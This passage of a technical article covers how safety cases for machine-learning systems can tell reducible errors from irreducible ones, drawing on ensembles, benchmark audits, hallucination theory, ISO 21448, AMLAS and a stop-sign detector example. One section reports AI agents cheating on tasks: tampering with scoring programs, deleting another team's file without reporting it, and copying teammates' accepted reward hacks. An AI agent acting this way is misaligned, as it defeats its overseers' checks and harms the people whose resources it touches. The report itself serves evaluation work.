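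A more recent paper, *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (Singh and Pakrashi, 2026), shows why annotators' disagreement can't replace a review. Singh and Pakrashi ran eight image classifiers on CIFAR-10H. On 5,044 of the 10,000 images, the people disagreed but all eight models gave the same answer. That answer was wrong on only 8 of the 5,044 images, though Singh and Pakrashi call these cases a critical failure because the models don't reveal the ambiguity. They count even a single dissenting vote as disagreement. If each of 51 annotators pressed the wrong key 2% of the time, 64% of perfectly clear images would show disagreement, the same share that Singh and Pakrashi found across the dataset.

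Their results for FER+, a set of faces labelled by emotion with up to ten human votes each, are more useful for choosing what to review. On 1,195 faces, the people disagreed among themselves but the models were unanimous, and most of the models were wrong on 103 of these. On another 1,376 faces, the people disagreed among themselves and so did the models, and most of the models were wrong on 497. The 103 are worth reviewing early because the models all make the same mistake on them, so comparing the models with each other would not reveal it.

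### Splitting the uncertainty for a single image

Reviewing thousands of failures is expensive, so developers would like a score that sorts them automatically. The usual candidate is an ensemble, a group of networks trained separately on the same task. Its uncertainty about one image is split using entropy, H, which is zero for a certain prediction and 1 bit for even odds between two classes:

total uncertainty = H(average of the networks' predictions)

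aleatoric part = average of H(each network's prediction)

epistemic part = total − aleatoric part

If two networks both give a 50% probability that a pedestrian is present, their total uncertainty is 1 bit, all of it aleatoric and supposedly irreducible. The total is also 1 bit if one network gives 100% and the other 0%, but then all of it is epistemic and supposedly reducible.

Inoshita and Ueno (2026), in *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift in Facial Expression Recognition*, tested this split on FERPlus (also called FER+). They trained five networks and measured how strongly each part correlated with annotators' disagreement about a face. The correlation was 0.657 for the aleatoric part and 0.586 for the epistemic part. A clean split would make the first high and the second much lower. The two parts were also almost equally useful for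 detecting artificially corrupted images, scoring 0.587 and 0.599 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing.

Inoshita and Ueno argue that the split is still useful because each part is slightly better at its own task. They used the epistemic part to try to reject corrupted images while keeping ambiguous but undamaged faces. When the threshold was set to reject 70% of the corrupted images, their method kept only 18% of the ambiguous faces, compared with 10% for an ordinary confidence score.

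Larger tests found even less separation. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, split the uncertainty of twelve methods on ImageNet into aleatoric and epistemic parts, which had a correlation of at least 0.78 for every method. Some correlation is unavoidable, because ImageNet has fewer ambiguous images for a model to learn from, but they estimate that this accounts for 0.45 at most. *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) varied the number of training examples and found that the aleatoric part changed too, although the ambiguity of a test image can't depend on how many other images a model has seen.

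The most serious problem for a safety case is that a defect shared by all the networks looks like irreducible uncertainty. Suppose every network in an ensemble has only the brightness cutoff from the smudge task. None can distinguish a smudge from an empty road, so they all give both a 9.4% probability of containing a pedestrian. Their predictions are identical, so the epistemic part is zero. The aleatoric part is 0.45 bits for each of these images, more than twice the true average of 0.21.

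The calibration paper *JUCAL* acknowledges this effect but argues that it vanishes with sufficiently flexible models. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, show that flexibility isn't enough, because training on limited data also requires methods that smooth a model's predictions. They trained an ensemble of neural networks on a curve with rapid wiggles and almost no noise at one end. The networks smoothed over the wiggles, reported the resulting error as noise and made nearly the same predictions. More data or less smoothing would have reduced that error, but the split counted it as irreducible.

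Disagreement between the networks also depends on how they were trained. Young proves that it can fall to zero while the networks still lack information that would change their answers. Young also shows that, in a case where networks fit their training data exactly, the disagreement comes from their random starting weights. A developer can then make the epistemic part larger or smaller just by changing the scale of those weights.

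*Can we trust our models?* (2026) argues that the split can be trusted locally if the model meets a condition called epistemic calibration. But the paper measures a model's bias against the average outcome for images that receive the same prediction, rather than against each image's true class probability. The brightness-cutoff ensemble's 9.4% prediction is right on average for the images that receive it, so this check wouldn't reveal that the ensemble doesn't distinguish smudges from empty roads.

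Developers who want to use a split can test it first. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) replaces 10% to 50% of the training labels with random ones, which should raise only the aleatoric part. It then divides the percentage rise in the epistemic part by the percentage rise in the aleatoric part. A ratio of zero means a clean separation, and the paper treats anything above 0.3 as substantial contamination. This test can't detect a defect that all the networks share, so an ensemble is best used to decide which failures to review first. Images where the networks disagree are good candidates for more training data, but the review should also include failures where they all agree.

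## Language models: flawed answer keys, hallucination and known ceilings

The Bayes error formula assumes that each input has one right class and that the model must choose a class. Both assumptions often fail for language models. A model asked for a prime number between 10 and 20 can correctly answer 11, 13, 17 or 19, and it can also reply that it doesn't know.

Having several right answers doesn't make a question ambiguous. For a question c, the best possible model gives the answer r that is most likely to be acceptable, so

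lowest error rate = E[1 − max_r P(r is acceptable | c)]

If every question has exactly one acceptable answer, this error is the ordinary Bayes error. The prime question adds nothing to it because all four primes are certain to be acceptable, but "When does the library close?" adds to it if the model can't determine which library the user means.

The option to decline matters more, because a model that declines every question never states a falsehood. The lowest possible rate of false answers is therefore always zero. The limit is on how many questions a model can answer correctly without also answering some falsely. A developer may be able to show that some unanswered questions are unavoidable, but the model could have said "I don't know" instead of giving any false answer. Declining more often would also lose some correct answers.

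### Errors in the answer key

If the answer key for the prime question lists only 13, a model that picks one of the four primes at random is marked wrong 75% of the time, even though its answers are always correct. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, looked for faulty keys and questions in 15 popular benchmarks. They gave each question to several models and inspected by hand every question on which at least one model was marked wrong. They corrected wrong keys and discarded questions that were contradictory, ambiguous or incomplete. One maths problem began with ten stalls of cows and then shared out more cows among "the twenty stalls". A reading test included the question "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?" because a worker had changed "is" to "isn't" to try to make it unanswerable.

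On most of the benchmarks, more than half of the models' apparent errors came from faulty questions or answer keys. The researchers discarded 352 of 600 questions about photographs from the VQA v2.0 benchmark. In a sample of 300 school maths problems from GSM8K, they counted 27 faulty items, or 9%, although the paper's introduction gives the figure as 5%. The leading models scored about 95% on GSM8K at the time, so faulty items could seem to explain all their errors.

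That conclusion would be wrong, because a model can match a faulty key and still fail on sound questions. Suppose a model's answers differ from the key on 15 of 300 questions, and 27 of the 300 are faulty. If the model matches the key on 17 of the faulty questions, only 10 of its 15 apparent errors come from them. The other 5 are real failures, on 1.8% of the 273 sound questions.

Vendrow and colleagues did find real failures, and on most of the cleaned benchmarks no model answered every question correctly. One question described someone stirring coffee with a pen, which was a bad idea "because it got full of ink". Most models said that "it" was the pen, not the coffee. When asked which of two events came second, several models named the earlier one more than 85% of the time. These models date from January 2025 and are much weaker than today's, which may no longer make these mistakes.

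The audit also missed some faults, because no human checked a question if every model's answer matched the key. But it was less one-sided than the ImageNet audit in the previous section, because a failure by one model led to a check of the question for all of them, including those that had matched a wrong key.

Researchers usually retire a benchmark once models score 90% to 95% on it, and attribute the remaining errors to noise. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that compares AI models, dropped the graduate-level science test GPQA Diamond from its main index because models had "saturated" it. Saturation is a good reason to stop ranking models by a test, but it doesn't show whether the remaining errors come from flawed questions or from the models. A developer who cites a saturated benchmark in a safety case still needs to check the errors one by one.

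### Why language models state falsehoods

Researchers call a plausible falsehood from a language model a hallucination. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that some hallucinations follow from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Their argument links writing to classification:

1. Divide all plausible statements into a set V of valid ones and a set E of false ones, and assume that the training text contains only valid ones.
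2. Make a test from equal parts of valid statements, drawn as in the training text, and false statements drawn at random. The task is to say which are valid.
3. Use the language model as the classifier. Count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of false statements.
4. Call the classifier's error rate on this test t. Then

rate of false statements ≥ 2t − |V|/|E| − δ

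Here δ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to statements above the cutoff and those statements' share of the training text.

The classifier can make two kinds of mistake, and both lead the model to write false statements. If the classifier accepts a falsehood, the model gives that falsehood a probability above 1/|E| and will sometimes write it. If the classifier rejects valid statements that make up 20% of the training text, a calibrated model draws 20% of its output from statements at or below that cutoff. Each valid statement in this group has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together they make up at most |V|/|E| of the model's output. That is very little, so the rest of the 20% must be false.

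The classifier is bound to do badly on facts that follow no pattern. Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays, so a model that has never seen the date can only guess. To estimate how often this happens, Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Alan Turing, which takes the share of observations seen exactly once as an estimate of the chance that the next one will be new. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

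The precise guarantee is weaker. Let s be the share of facts seen once, N the number of training examples and w the number of wrong answers to each question, which is 364 for birthdays. With at least 99% probability,

rate of false statements ≥ s − 2/w − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

If the model is perfectly calibrated and s is 20%, this guarantees a rate of at least 18% with 100 million training examples and at least 7.7% with a million. With 10,000 examples, it gives no guarantee.

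The theorem also requires that the right answers are random and independent, and that there is only one way to write each answer. Real training text contains errors, which would tend to make the model worse. The most important condition is calibration, which pretraining encourages because a miscalibrated model could reduce its loss just by rescaling its probabilities. The later stages of training, which reward chosen behaviour, can undo this calibration.

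*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proved an earlier version that left out questions and the option to decline. *Innovation* (2026) separates that work's claim that a calibrated model must sometimes hallucinate from its claim that the rate is close to the probability of meeting an unseen fact. An assessor needs the claim about the rate, because a model that hallucinates once in a billion answers would satisfy the first claim.

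Neither version gives a Bayes error. A person has one birthday, so the Bayes error for a question about it is zero. Birthdays are like the task in which a single coin toss permanently fixed each image's label, because there is no pattern to learn but anyone can look up the answer. The theorem limits what a model can learn from a particular body of text, and a developer can get past that limit with more text or a database.

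Kalai and colleagues also point out that hallucinations are inevitable only for models that have been pretrained but not trained further. A program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know" never hallucinates. It is badly calibrated by the theorem's definition, but this doesn't harm its users. A developer therefore can't use the theorem to excuse false statements by a finished product.

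Some false or nonsensical output occurs because the type of model is too limited. Older language models predicted each word from the previous two. Such a model can't correctly complete both "She lost it and was completely out of" (her mind) and "He lost it and was completely out of" (his mind), because it uses only the words "out of". Its error rate on the pair is at least 50%, while a model that uses the whole sentence can get both right. This is approximation error, like the brightness cutoff's in the first section.

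### How often models guess

Kalai and colleagues blame the way benchmarks are graded for much of the hallucination that remains after later training. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know". On those nine, guessing a birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, scores better on average than admitting ignorance.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, a test of 6,000 factual questions, penalises wrong answers instead. Its "hallucination rate" is how often a model guessed rather than declined, among the questions it did not answer correctly. The table combines figures from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026).

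| Model | Hallucination rate | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | October |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | October |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | October |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50% | October |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 55% | November |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | November |

A low rate alone proves little, because a model that declined every question would score 0%. But out of every 100 questions, Argon answered about 48 correctly and 2 incorrectly, and declined 50. Carbon answered about 58 correctly and 5 incorrectly, and declined 37.

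Argon and Carbon scored 46 and 54 overall on the test, roughly their percentage of right answers minus their percentage of wrong ones. If the same formula applies to Claude Opus 5.5, its score of 48 implies about 65 right answers and 17 wrong ones per 100 questions. Opus would then give more right answers than either Gemini model, but also several times as many wrong ones. Most of those wrong answers look fixable, since Argon and Carbon were able to answer around half the questions and decline nearly all the rest.

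The rates don't show exactly how much is fixable, because each model's rate covers a different set of questions, the ones that model failed. Some answers may also have been marked wrong because of errors in the answer key, since a language model wrote the test questions.

Hallucination rates for the same model can vary widely between tests. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave a rate of 4.2% and, later the same day, 2%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate of the model's performance. Artificial Analysis measured 50% for the same model. A safety case that quotes a hallucination rate has to state which questions the rate covers and what it is a percentage of.

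### Benchmarks with a known ceiling

Nobody knows the best possible score on most benchmarks, but a designer can set it in advance by making the answer key partly random. This can reveal contamination, which occurs when a model has already seen the answers. Ushio and colleagues credit a 2026 paper by Ishida and colleagues with suggesting that estimates of the best achievable performance can help detect contamination.

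A designer could build such a benchmark by writing 1,000 questions with exactly two acceptable answers each, such as "Name a prime number between 12 and 18", and tossing a coin to decide whether 13 or 17 goes into the answer key. Nothing in the question depends on the toss, so even a perfect model matches the key only half the time, whichever prime it picks. The best achievable score is therefore 50% on average, with a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points.

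A model that scores 56% has probably seen some of the answer key, because a perfect model that had not seen the key would score that high only about once in 12,000 tries. A model that has memorised a share m of the key, and gives an acceptable answer to every other question, scores m + (1 − m)/2 on average, so a score of 56% suggests it memorised about 12% of the key.

This test can miss small leaks. Memorising 4% of the key raises a perfect model's expected score to 52%, which it would reach by luck about one time in nine without a leak. The test can also miss larger leaks in weaker models. If a model has memorised 12% of the key but gives acceptable answers to only 80% of the other questions, its expected score is 47%, which is below the 50% ceiling. A score well above 50% is strong evidence of a leak, but a score below 50% doesn't rule one out.

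On CIFAR-10H, a model beat the supposed limit because the estimate of the limit was wrong. That can't be the explanation here if the tosses were fair and the questions contain no clue to their results. A model could exceed the ceiling because it saw the key in training, but an agent could also do so by finding the key online during the test. The US standards agency, NIST, calls it "solution contamination" when an AI agent solves a test task with information that the test's designers did not mean it to have.

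The random key makes the benchmark worse at comparing models. Two models that give acceptable answers 90% and 96% of the time would score 45% and 48%. If each model answers its own set of questions, telling them apart takes about 15 times as many questions as with a key that accepts both answers.

### Breaking a clear rule

An AI agent that must finish a task without breaking a stated rule can always stop and report that it failed, so the lowest possible rate of rule-breaking is zero, as it is for false statements. A violation can be attributed to ambiguous labels only if people who know the rule and the situation disagree about whether the agent broke it.

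The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, which ran 20 models through the same 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring program and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). One agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using, and didn't report it. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least often, in 0.8% of runs, and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most often, in 62.8%.

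Like any better model's result, Astra's puts an upper bound on the unavoidable cheating rate. At least 62 of Gemini 3.8 Flash's 62.8 percentage points were therefore avoidable in these scenarios. Google's own Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, so OpenAI is hardly the only company that knows how to avoid most of this cheating. But the comparison doesn't show which change in training made the difference, or whether the same change would work on Flash. It also doesn't show how many tasks each model completed honestly, which matters because an agent that gave up immediately would never cheat.

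The range also doesn't show that Astra's remaining 0.8% is unavoidable. It is an average over 25 scenarios, so Astra could be cheating in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the others. An assessor should ask for the results by scenario, since a failure concentrated in one scenario is easier to investigate and may be more dangerous.

Measured cheating rates can also be too low. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used a language model to monitor records of its own tests for cheating, and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports that explicit warnings cut the cheating rate of 22 models on a security benchmark from 33.0% to 8.5%.

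A low cheating rate in one setting may not carry over to another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on agents that could see their teammates' work. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A developer who plans to use agents in teams can't rely on a cheating rate measured on single agents.

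### Judging harmful content

Companies also use language models to decide whether a message is harmful. People with different views on what counts as an insult, for example, may disagree about that however much they learn about the message.

In a hypothetical example, two equally large groups of annotators label 1,000 messages. Everyone agrees on 900, but on the other 100, everyone in group A says "harmful" and everyone in group B says "acceptable". The votes on those 100 split evenly, so the direct estimator from the section on repeated labels gives a Bayes error of 5%. But the annotator's group fully determines the answer on the disputed messages. A classifier that knew the group could predict every answer correctly, so the Bayes error would be zero.

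The 5% is still a limit on predicting a randomly chosen annotator's answer from the message alone. It isn't a limit on making the right decision, because the votes don't establish which group is right. The estimate also depends on whom the developer recruits. If 80% of the annotators come from group A, it falls to 2%, although neither the messages nor anyone's opinions have changed. The most accurate classifier then gives group A's answer on all 100 disputed messages, so all its errors are disagreements with group B. A developer should therefore report error rates for each group as well as the average.

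Asking the same people again some weeks later can help separate carelessness from differences in values. People will probably repeat an answer that reflects their values but give a different one if they pressed the wrong key the first time.

For a safety case, it is usually better to ask trained reviewers whether a message breaks a written policy than to ask "Is this harmful?" Disagreement about the policy's meaning is then often reducible, because the developer can rewrite an unclear clause. If the policy clearly forbids a message and the classifier lets it through, the classifier has made an error, even if half the public would have allowed the message. Estimating the Bayes error cannot show whether the policy itself is right.

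## What safety standards and published safety arguments say about residual errors

ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise when hardware and software work as designed but a function is too limited for the situation, such as when a detector misses a pedestrian in fog. ISO/PAS 8800, a newer document on AI in road vehicles, builds on it. Developers who follow these documents have to show that the remaining risk is acceptable, which is different from showing that it can't be reduced further.

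### Acceptable risk in ISO 21448

ISO 21448 calls a limitation like the detector's a "functional insufficiency" and a condition that exposes it, such as the fog, a "triggering condition". *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (Burton and Herd, 2023) explains that developers look for as many triggering conditions as they can, make the system safe under those they find, and try to keep the number of undiscovered ones small. They also set acceptance criteria, such as a maximum accident rate, and derive targets from them for each part of the system.

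An insufficiency can be in the specification or in the performance. The Tempe software's specification was insufficient because it didn't allow for jaywalkers. A detector that misses a pedestrian in a dark smudge has a performance insufficiency, whether the cause is a crude brightness cutoff or an image that no classifier could resolve. The distinction between specification and performance therefore doesn't separate reducible errors from irreducible ones.

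Burton and Herd express the target for a trained model as a probability. As long as the assumptions about its use hold, the model must behave as promised at least as often as the acceptance criterion requires. If the criterion allows failures on 1% of inputs, a model with an error rate of 0.8% passes and one with a rate of 6.1% fails, regardless of how many of their errors are fixable.

### A stop-sign detector in fog

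In January 2025, BSI, the British standards body, published *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), a worked example that develops a safety argument for a camera-based traffic sign detector. One requirement is that the detector must find a stop sign, in the right place, in 95% of the frames taken within 80 metres of the sign. The figure depends on how many missed signs per 1,000 miles are tolerable, how many frames the car needs and how quickly it can brake. The permitted 5% of misses is therefore based on what the car can tolerate rather than on what a classifier could achieve.

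A per-frame target also doesn't specify how the misses are grouped. Suppose a car passes 100 stop signs and takes 100 frames of each. If the detector misses five frames of every sign, it meets the 95% target and the car can still stop every time. It also meets the target if it misses every frame of five signs and no frames of the rest, but then the car drives through five junctions without stopping. Ambiguous images make the second pattern more likely, because fog that hides a sign in one frame usually hides it in the next.

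ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to tell the team responsible for the whole vehicle if the AI system doesn't fully meet its safety requirements, or meets them for only some inputs. Developers must also record the known insufficiencies and the conditions in which each occurs. In the BSI example, testers added artificial haze to images to imitate fog. The detector's mean average precision, a score that combines missed signs, false detections and position errors, had to be at least 0.9. The detector met this requirement up to a haze level of 0.5.

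Hawkins lists several responses to a detector that falls short: refining the requirements, changing the design, improving the data, or renegotiating what the vehicle has to do, for example by allowing it to drive only up to a certain level of fog. Knowing the Bayes error at each haze level would help choose among these. More training images are worth collecting only if a better model could still read the signs through the haze.

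The example requires the detector to spot stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver, and this comparison could help tell fixable errors from irreducible ones. If people do better than the detector on the same frames, some of its errors are fixable, but a tie would show only that the detector meets the requirement.

None of the requirements that Hawkins lists from ISO/PAS 8800 calls for an estimate of the Bayes error. The example doesn't contain one either, but it covers only part of the document.

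### What AMLAS asks developers to justify

AMLAS is a University of York method for building a safety case for a machine-learning component while developing the component. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes its six stages using the same stop-sign detector. The stages cover scope, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment, and each ends with a written argument. The table relates the main justifications to the sources of error described in the first section, a comparison AMLAS doesn't make.

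| What the developer has to justify | Source of error it concerns |
|---|---|
| The performance requirements are strict enough for safety | Total error, whatever its source |
| The data is relevant, complete, accurate and balanced | Estimation error and wrong labels |
| The type of model is appropriate | Approximation error |
| The model's parameters and the training process are appropriate | Estimation error |
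| Monitoring will deal with broken assumptions during use | Changes in operating conditions |

AMLAS doesn't require an estimate of the Bayes error or evidence that the remaining errors are unavoidable, so DataEval's suggestion of checking an operational requirement against an estimated limit goes beyond it. In the example, Paterson and colleagues justify using YOLO, a widely used type of object detector, by its success in similar applications. That success is a reason to think YOLO is good enough, but another model might still make fewer errors.

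A developer who adds such an estimate to an AMLAS safety case must check which data it comes from, because developers deliberately include a larger share of difficult cases in the verification data than occurs on the road. In the earlier table of driving conditions, 10% of images were taken at night, the model's overall error rate was 0.98% and the Bayes error was 0.68%. If 15% of the verification images are taken at night, the Bayes error for that set is 0.92%. Subtracting this from the model's error rate on the road makes only 0.06 percentage points look fixable, when the true figure is 0.3.

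Some hazards don't show up in the error rate. When developers applied AMLAS to a system that helps diagnose prostate cancer, its use in practice revealed a hazard that the original analysis missed. The system could correctly classify a sample as cancerous but mark too little of the cancerous tissue on its map.

### Combining confidence with failure-free operation

The 2020 framework by Zhao and colleagues gives the Bayes error an explicit place in a safety case. They write that developers estimate it "implicitly" at the start of a project, but they provide no method for doing so and no value. Most of the framework is about turning confidence in the development work into a prediction of future failures.

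For this they use conservative Bayesian inference. Ordinary Bayesian analysis starts with a probability for every possible failure rate, which an assessor can rarely justify. The conservative version needs only a partial statement, such as "we are 90% confident that the detector fails on at most 1 in 10,000 demands", and assumes the worst about everything else. A demand is an occasion on which the system has to act. Suppose the detector then handles 1,000 independent demands without a failure:

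1. Give the 90% the worst failure rate that the statement allows, 1 in 10,000. A detector with this rate would get through 1,000 demands without a failure 90.5% of the time.
2. Give the other 10% whichever higher failure rate makes the final result worst. A very high rate would almost certainly have caused a failure already, and a rate just above 1 in 10,000 would do little harm. The worst choice is about 1 in 880, which would produce 1,000 successes 32% of the time.
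3. Update both probabilities. The first becomes 0.9 × 0.905 = 0.814 and the second 0.1 × 0.32 = 0.032, so the chance that the detector has the higher rate is 0.032/0.846, or 3.8%.
4. Average the two failure rates using the new probabilities. The chance of failure on the next demand is at most 0.014%, or about 1 in 7,200.

The table repeats the calculation with other values.

| Initial confidence | No demands yet | 1,000 successes | 10,000 successes |
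|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2,600 | 1 in 7,800 |
| 90% | 1 in 10 | 1 in 7,200 | 1 in 9,600 |

The result never gets better than 1 in 10,000, however long the detector runs without a failure, because the initial statement allows that rate. The result also depends heavily on the initial 90% confidence, since 1,000 successes alone show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 330. An assessor should therefore examine the basis for the 90% at least as closely as the operating record.

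Zhao and colleagues show how formal verification, a mathematical proof about a network's behaviour, might justify confidence in a limit on its failure rate. The proof establishes that the network gives the same answer for every input within a fixed distance of a sample. If such regions cover 99.99% of the inputs that occur in operation, and the network is right about the samples, its failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000. An assessor with 10% doubt about the proof and its assumptions could then be 90% confident in that limit. This is hard in practice because, as Paterson and colleagues point out, such proofs don't yet scale to networks as large as those used in many industrial applications.

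Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that linking most other development work to a numerical reduction in error is an open problem, and expect developers to rely on expert judgement and experience with similar networks. They also leave open how to justify two assumptions behind the inference: that demands are independent, which consecutive camera frames clearly aren't, and that operating conditions stay the same.

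The inference also works best when failures are very rare. A stop-sign detector that misses 5% of frames has less than a 1% chance of getting through 100 independent frames without a miss. Some versions of the inference allow a few failures, but it would make more sense to treat a whole encounter with a sign as one demand.

### The Bayes error inside the framework

Zhao and colleagues suggest that good development work could justify some confidence that the approximation and estimation errors are both zero. The failure rate would then equal the Bayes error. Suppose a developer is 90% confident of this and estimates the Bayes error at 1 in 10,000. After 1,000 successes, the calculation again gives a failure probability of 1 in 7,200. But if the true Bayes error is 1 in 1,000, the real failure rate is at least seven times the calculated one. Testing might not reveal the mistake, because even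 a system that fails 1 time in 1,000 has a 37% chance of 1,000 successes in a row.

Underestimating the Bayes error is therefore the dangerous mistake in this calculation, because it makes the system look more reliable than it can be. But when a developer argues that the remaining failures are unavoidable, the dangerous mistake is overestimating it. Using a single best estimate for both arguments would be unsafe, so a safety case that makes both needs an upper bound on the Bayes error for the reliability claim and a lower bound for the claim that the failures are unavoidable.

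The framework's definition of failure also conflicts with its use of the Bayes error. By this definition, every input has one true answer, and the network fails whenever it gives a different one. A classifier that always gave the true answer would therefore never fail, so the Bayes error would be zero. Yet Zhao and colleagues allow the Bayes error to be above zero because people may label the same image differently.

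A pedestrian is present in 60% of the dark smudges, but the definition requires a single answer for the image. If that answer is "pedestrian", a detector that always outputs "pedestrian" has no recorded failures on smudges, although 40% of its outputs are false alarms. If the answer is "no pedestrian", a detector can miss every person who appears as a smudge and still have no recorded failures. Comparing the network's output with what was on the road each time fixes this. The Bayes error then depends on how often the same image comes from different scenes, and disagreement between labellers is only evidence of that.

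The formal verification example has a similar problem. It assumes that inputs close to each other have the same true answer, but two identical smudges can have different true answers.

Several members of the team later developed a more detailed way to estimate reliability. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2022) estimate the probability that a classifier is wrong about a random input by combining how often different inputs occur in operation with how likely the classifier is to give a wrong answer when an input changes slightly. They derive a safety target for the classifier from the target for the whole system, using hazard analysis and fault trees, which trace a system failure back to its possible causes. They applied the approach to simulated underwater vehicles and a physical ground vehicle.

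Dong and colleagues determine the right answer for a slightly changed image by assuming that images of different classes are at least a certain distance apart. This assumption is reasonable for clear images but excludes ambiguous ones, so a developer who expects many smudged images would have to account for them separately.

### Uncertainty in the argument itself

A safety case can be wrong even if every number in it is correct. Burton and Herd trace this to uncertainty in the task and its environment, the data, and the model, which makes it harder to know whether the argument holds. They use four levels of uncertainty from the economist Sheila Dow to judge how much confidence a piece of evidence deserves. These levels might also apply to an estimate of the Bayes error.

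| Level | Source of uncertainty | In an estimate of the Bayes error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chance in the world | The same image can come from different scenes |
| 2 | Limited statistical confidence | The sample of images is small |
| 3 | Incomplete or unsuitable evidence | Annotators' votes may not reflect what was on the road |
| 4 | Lack of knowledge about how the system and its surroundings work | Similar images may not have similar class probabilities |

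A confidence interval covers only the second level. An estimate of 6.1% with a margin of 0.2 points could still be several points too high if the annotators saw blurred images or the nearest neighbours were too far away. Burton and Herd conclude that a safety argument must combine numbers with reasons to trust the assumptions behind them, and that developers should keep checking those assumptions after the system enters service.

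They also suggest simplifying the task, for example by detecting all obstacles, human or not, because nobody can fully define what a pedestrian looks like. Like merging pedestrians and cyclists into one class, this can lower the Bayes error by making some confusions irrelevant. The car would then also brake for some harmless objects, so the developer would need to account for those stops.

### Estimating failure rates by situation

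Herd, Zacchi and Burton (2024) expressed safety arguments as contracts, in which a component guarantees certain behaviour as long as stated assumptions hold. Their contracts didn't distinguish between operating conditions. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) adds a separate guarantee for each situation, such as rain at night, and updates it as results come in. When the situation is uncertain, it divides each result among the possible situations. In a simulation with eight situations and known failure rates, its estimates of the failure rates approached the true values over 5,000 cycles, but stayed less certain for the rarer situations.

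The team then tested a YOLO detector on 10,000 images from BDD100K, a collection of driving scenes. The table shows how many of the people in those images the detector found.

| Situation | Detected | Missed | Estimated detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% |

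CUBICS adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each count, so the estimate for fog is 6/24 instead of 5/22. This makes estimates from tiny samples less extreme. For example, the images contained only one truck in fog at night, which the detector missed, and the estimated detection rate there is one third instead of zero.

With only 22 people in fog, the 95% range for the detection rate runs from about 10% to 44%. Herd and colleagues classify this situation as one where performance appears adequate but uncertain, and recommend more testing or restricting use. But even the top of the range is far below the overall rate of 65.3%, so the detector very probably has a real weakness in fog. The evidence would be weaker if several of the 22 people were in the same image, because the detector's results for them might not be independent.

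Mistakes in identifying the situation are more dangerous than Herd and colleagues suggest. If wrong weather labels moved 1% of the clear daytime results into the fog category, the estimated detection rate in fog would double to 51%. CUBICS's uncertainty score for fog, which is 1 with no data and falls towards zero as results accumulate, would drop from 0.083 to 0.030 because the formula counts every misplaced result as additional evidence. This implies that such mistakes make the results overconfident, contrary to the paper's conclusion that they mainly blur the differences between situations.

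Dividing the data more finely also quickly reduces the number of results for each situation. Ten yes-or-no conditions, such as rain or darkness, create 1,024 situations, so the 24,650 people in the test would provide an average of 24 results for each, about as many as there were for fog at dawn or dusk.

CUBICS estimates how often the detector fails, so it can't show how many of the failures are avoidable. The low detection rate in fog could mean that the people were not visible in the images, or that the detector was trained on too few foggy scenes. The second explanation is plausible because foggy scenes were rare in the test images and probably in the training images too. The detector missed only 17 people, so reviewers could check whether each one was visible in the image.

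## Writing and challenging the argument, with a worked example

Suppose a developer wants approval for a car to drive at night on one route. The car's pedestrian classifier processes one camera frame at a time and is wrong on 4.0% of frames, but the safety requirement allows only 1%. The developer writes that the remaining errors are unavoidable and asks for a looser requirement. Its evidence is a Bayes error estimate of 3.8%, made with a nearest-neighbour method and an embedding. The developer and all the figures are fictitious.

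The assessor asks for two more measurements on 10,000 test frames, for which lidar and later frames show what was really on the road:

- Two annotators, who see only the camera frames and work independently, disagree on 3.0% of them.
- A larger model trained on the same data is wrong on 2.6%.

The Cover–Hart formula converts the 3.0% disagreement into a lower bound of (1 − √(1 − 0.06))/2, or 1.5%. The larger model's error rate supplies the upper bound. This gives

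1.5% ≤ Bayes error ≤ 2.6%

1.4 points ≤ reducible error ≤ 2.5 points

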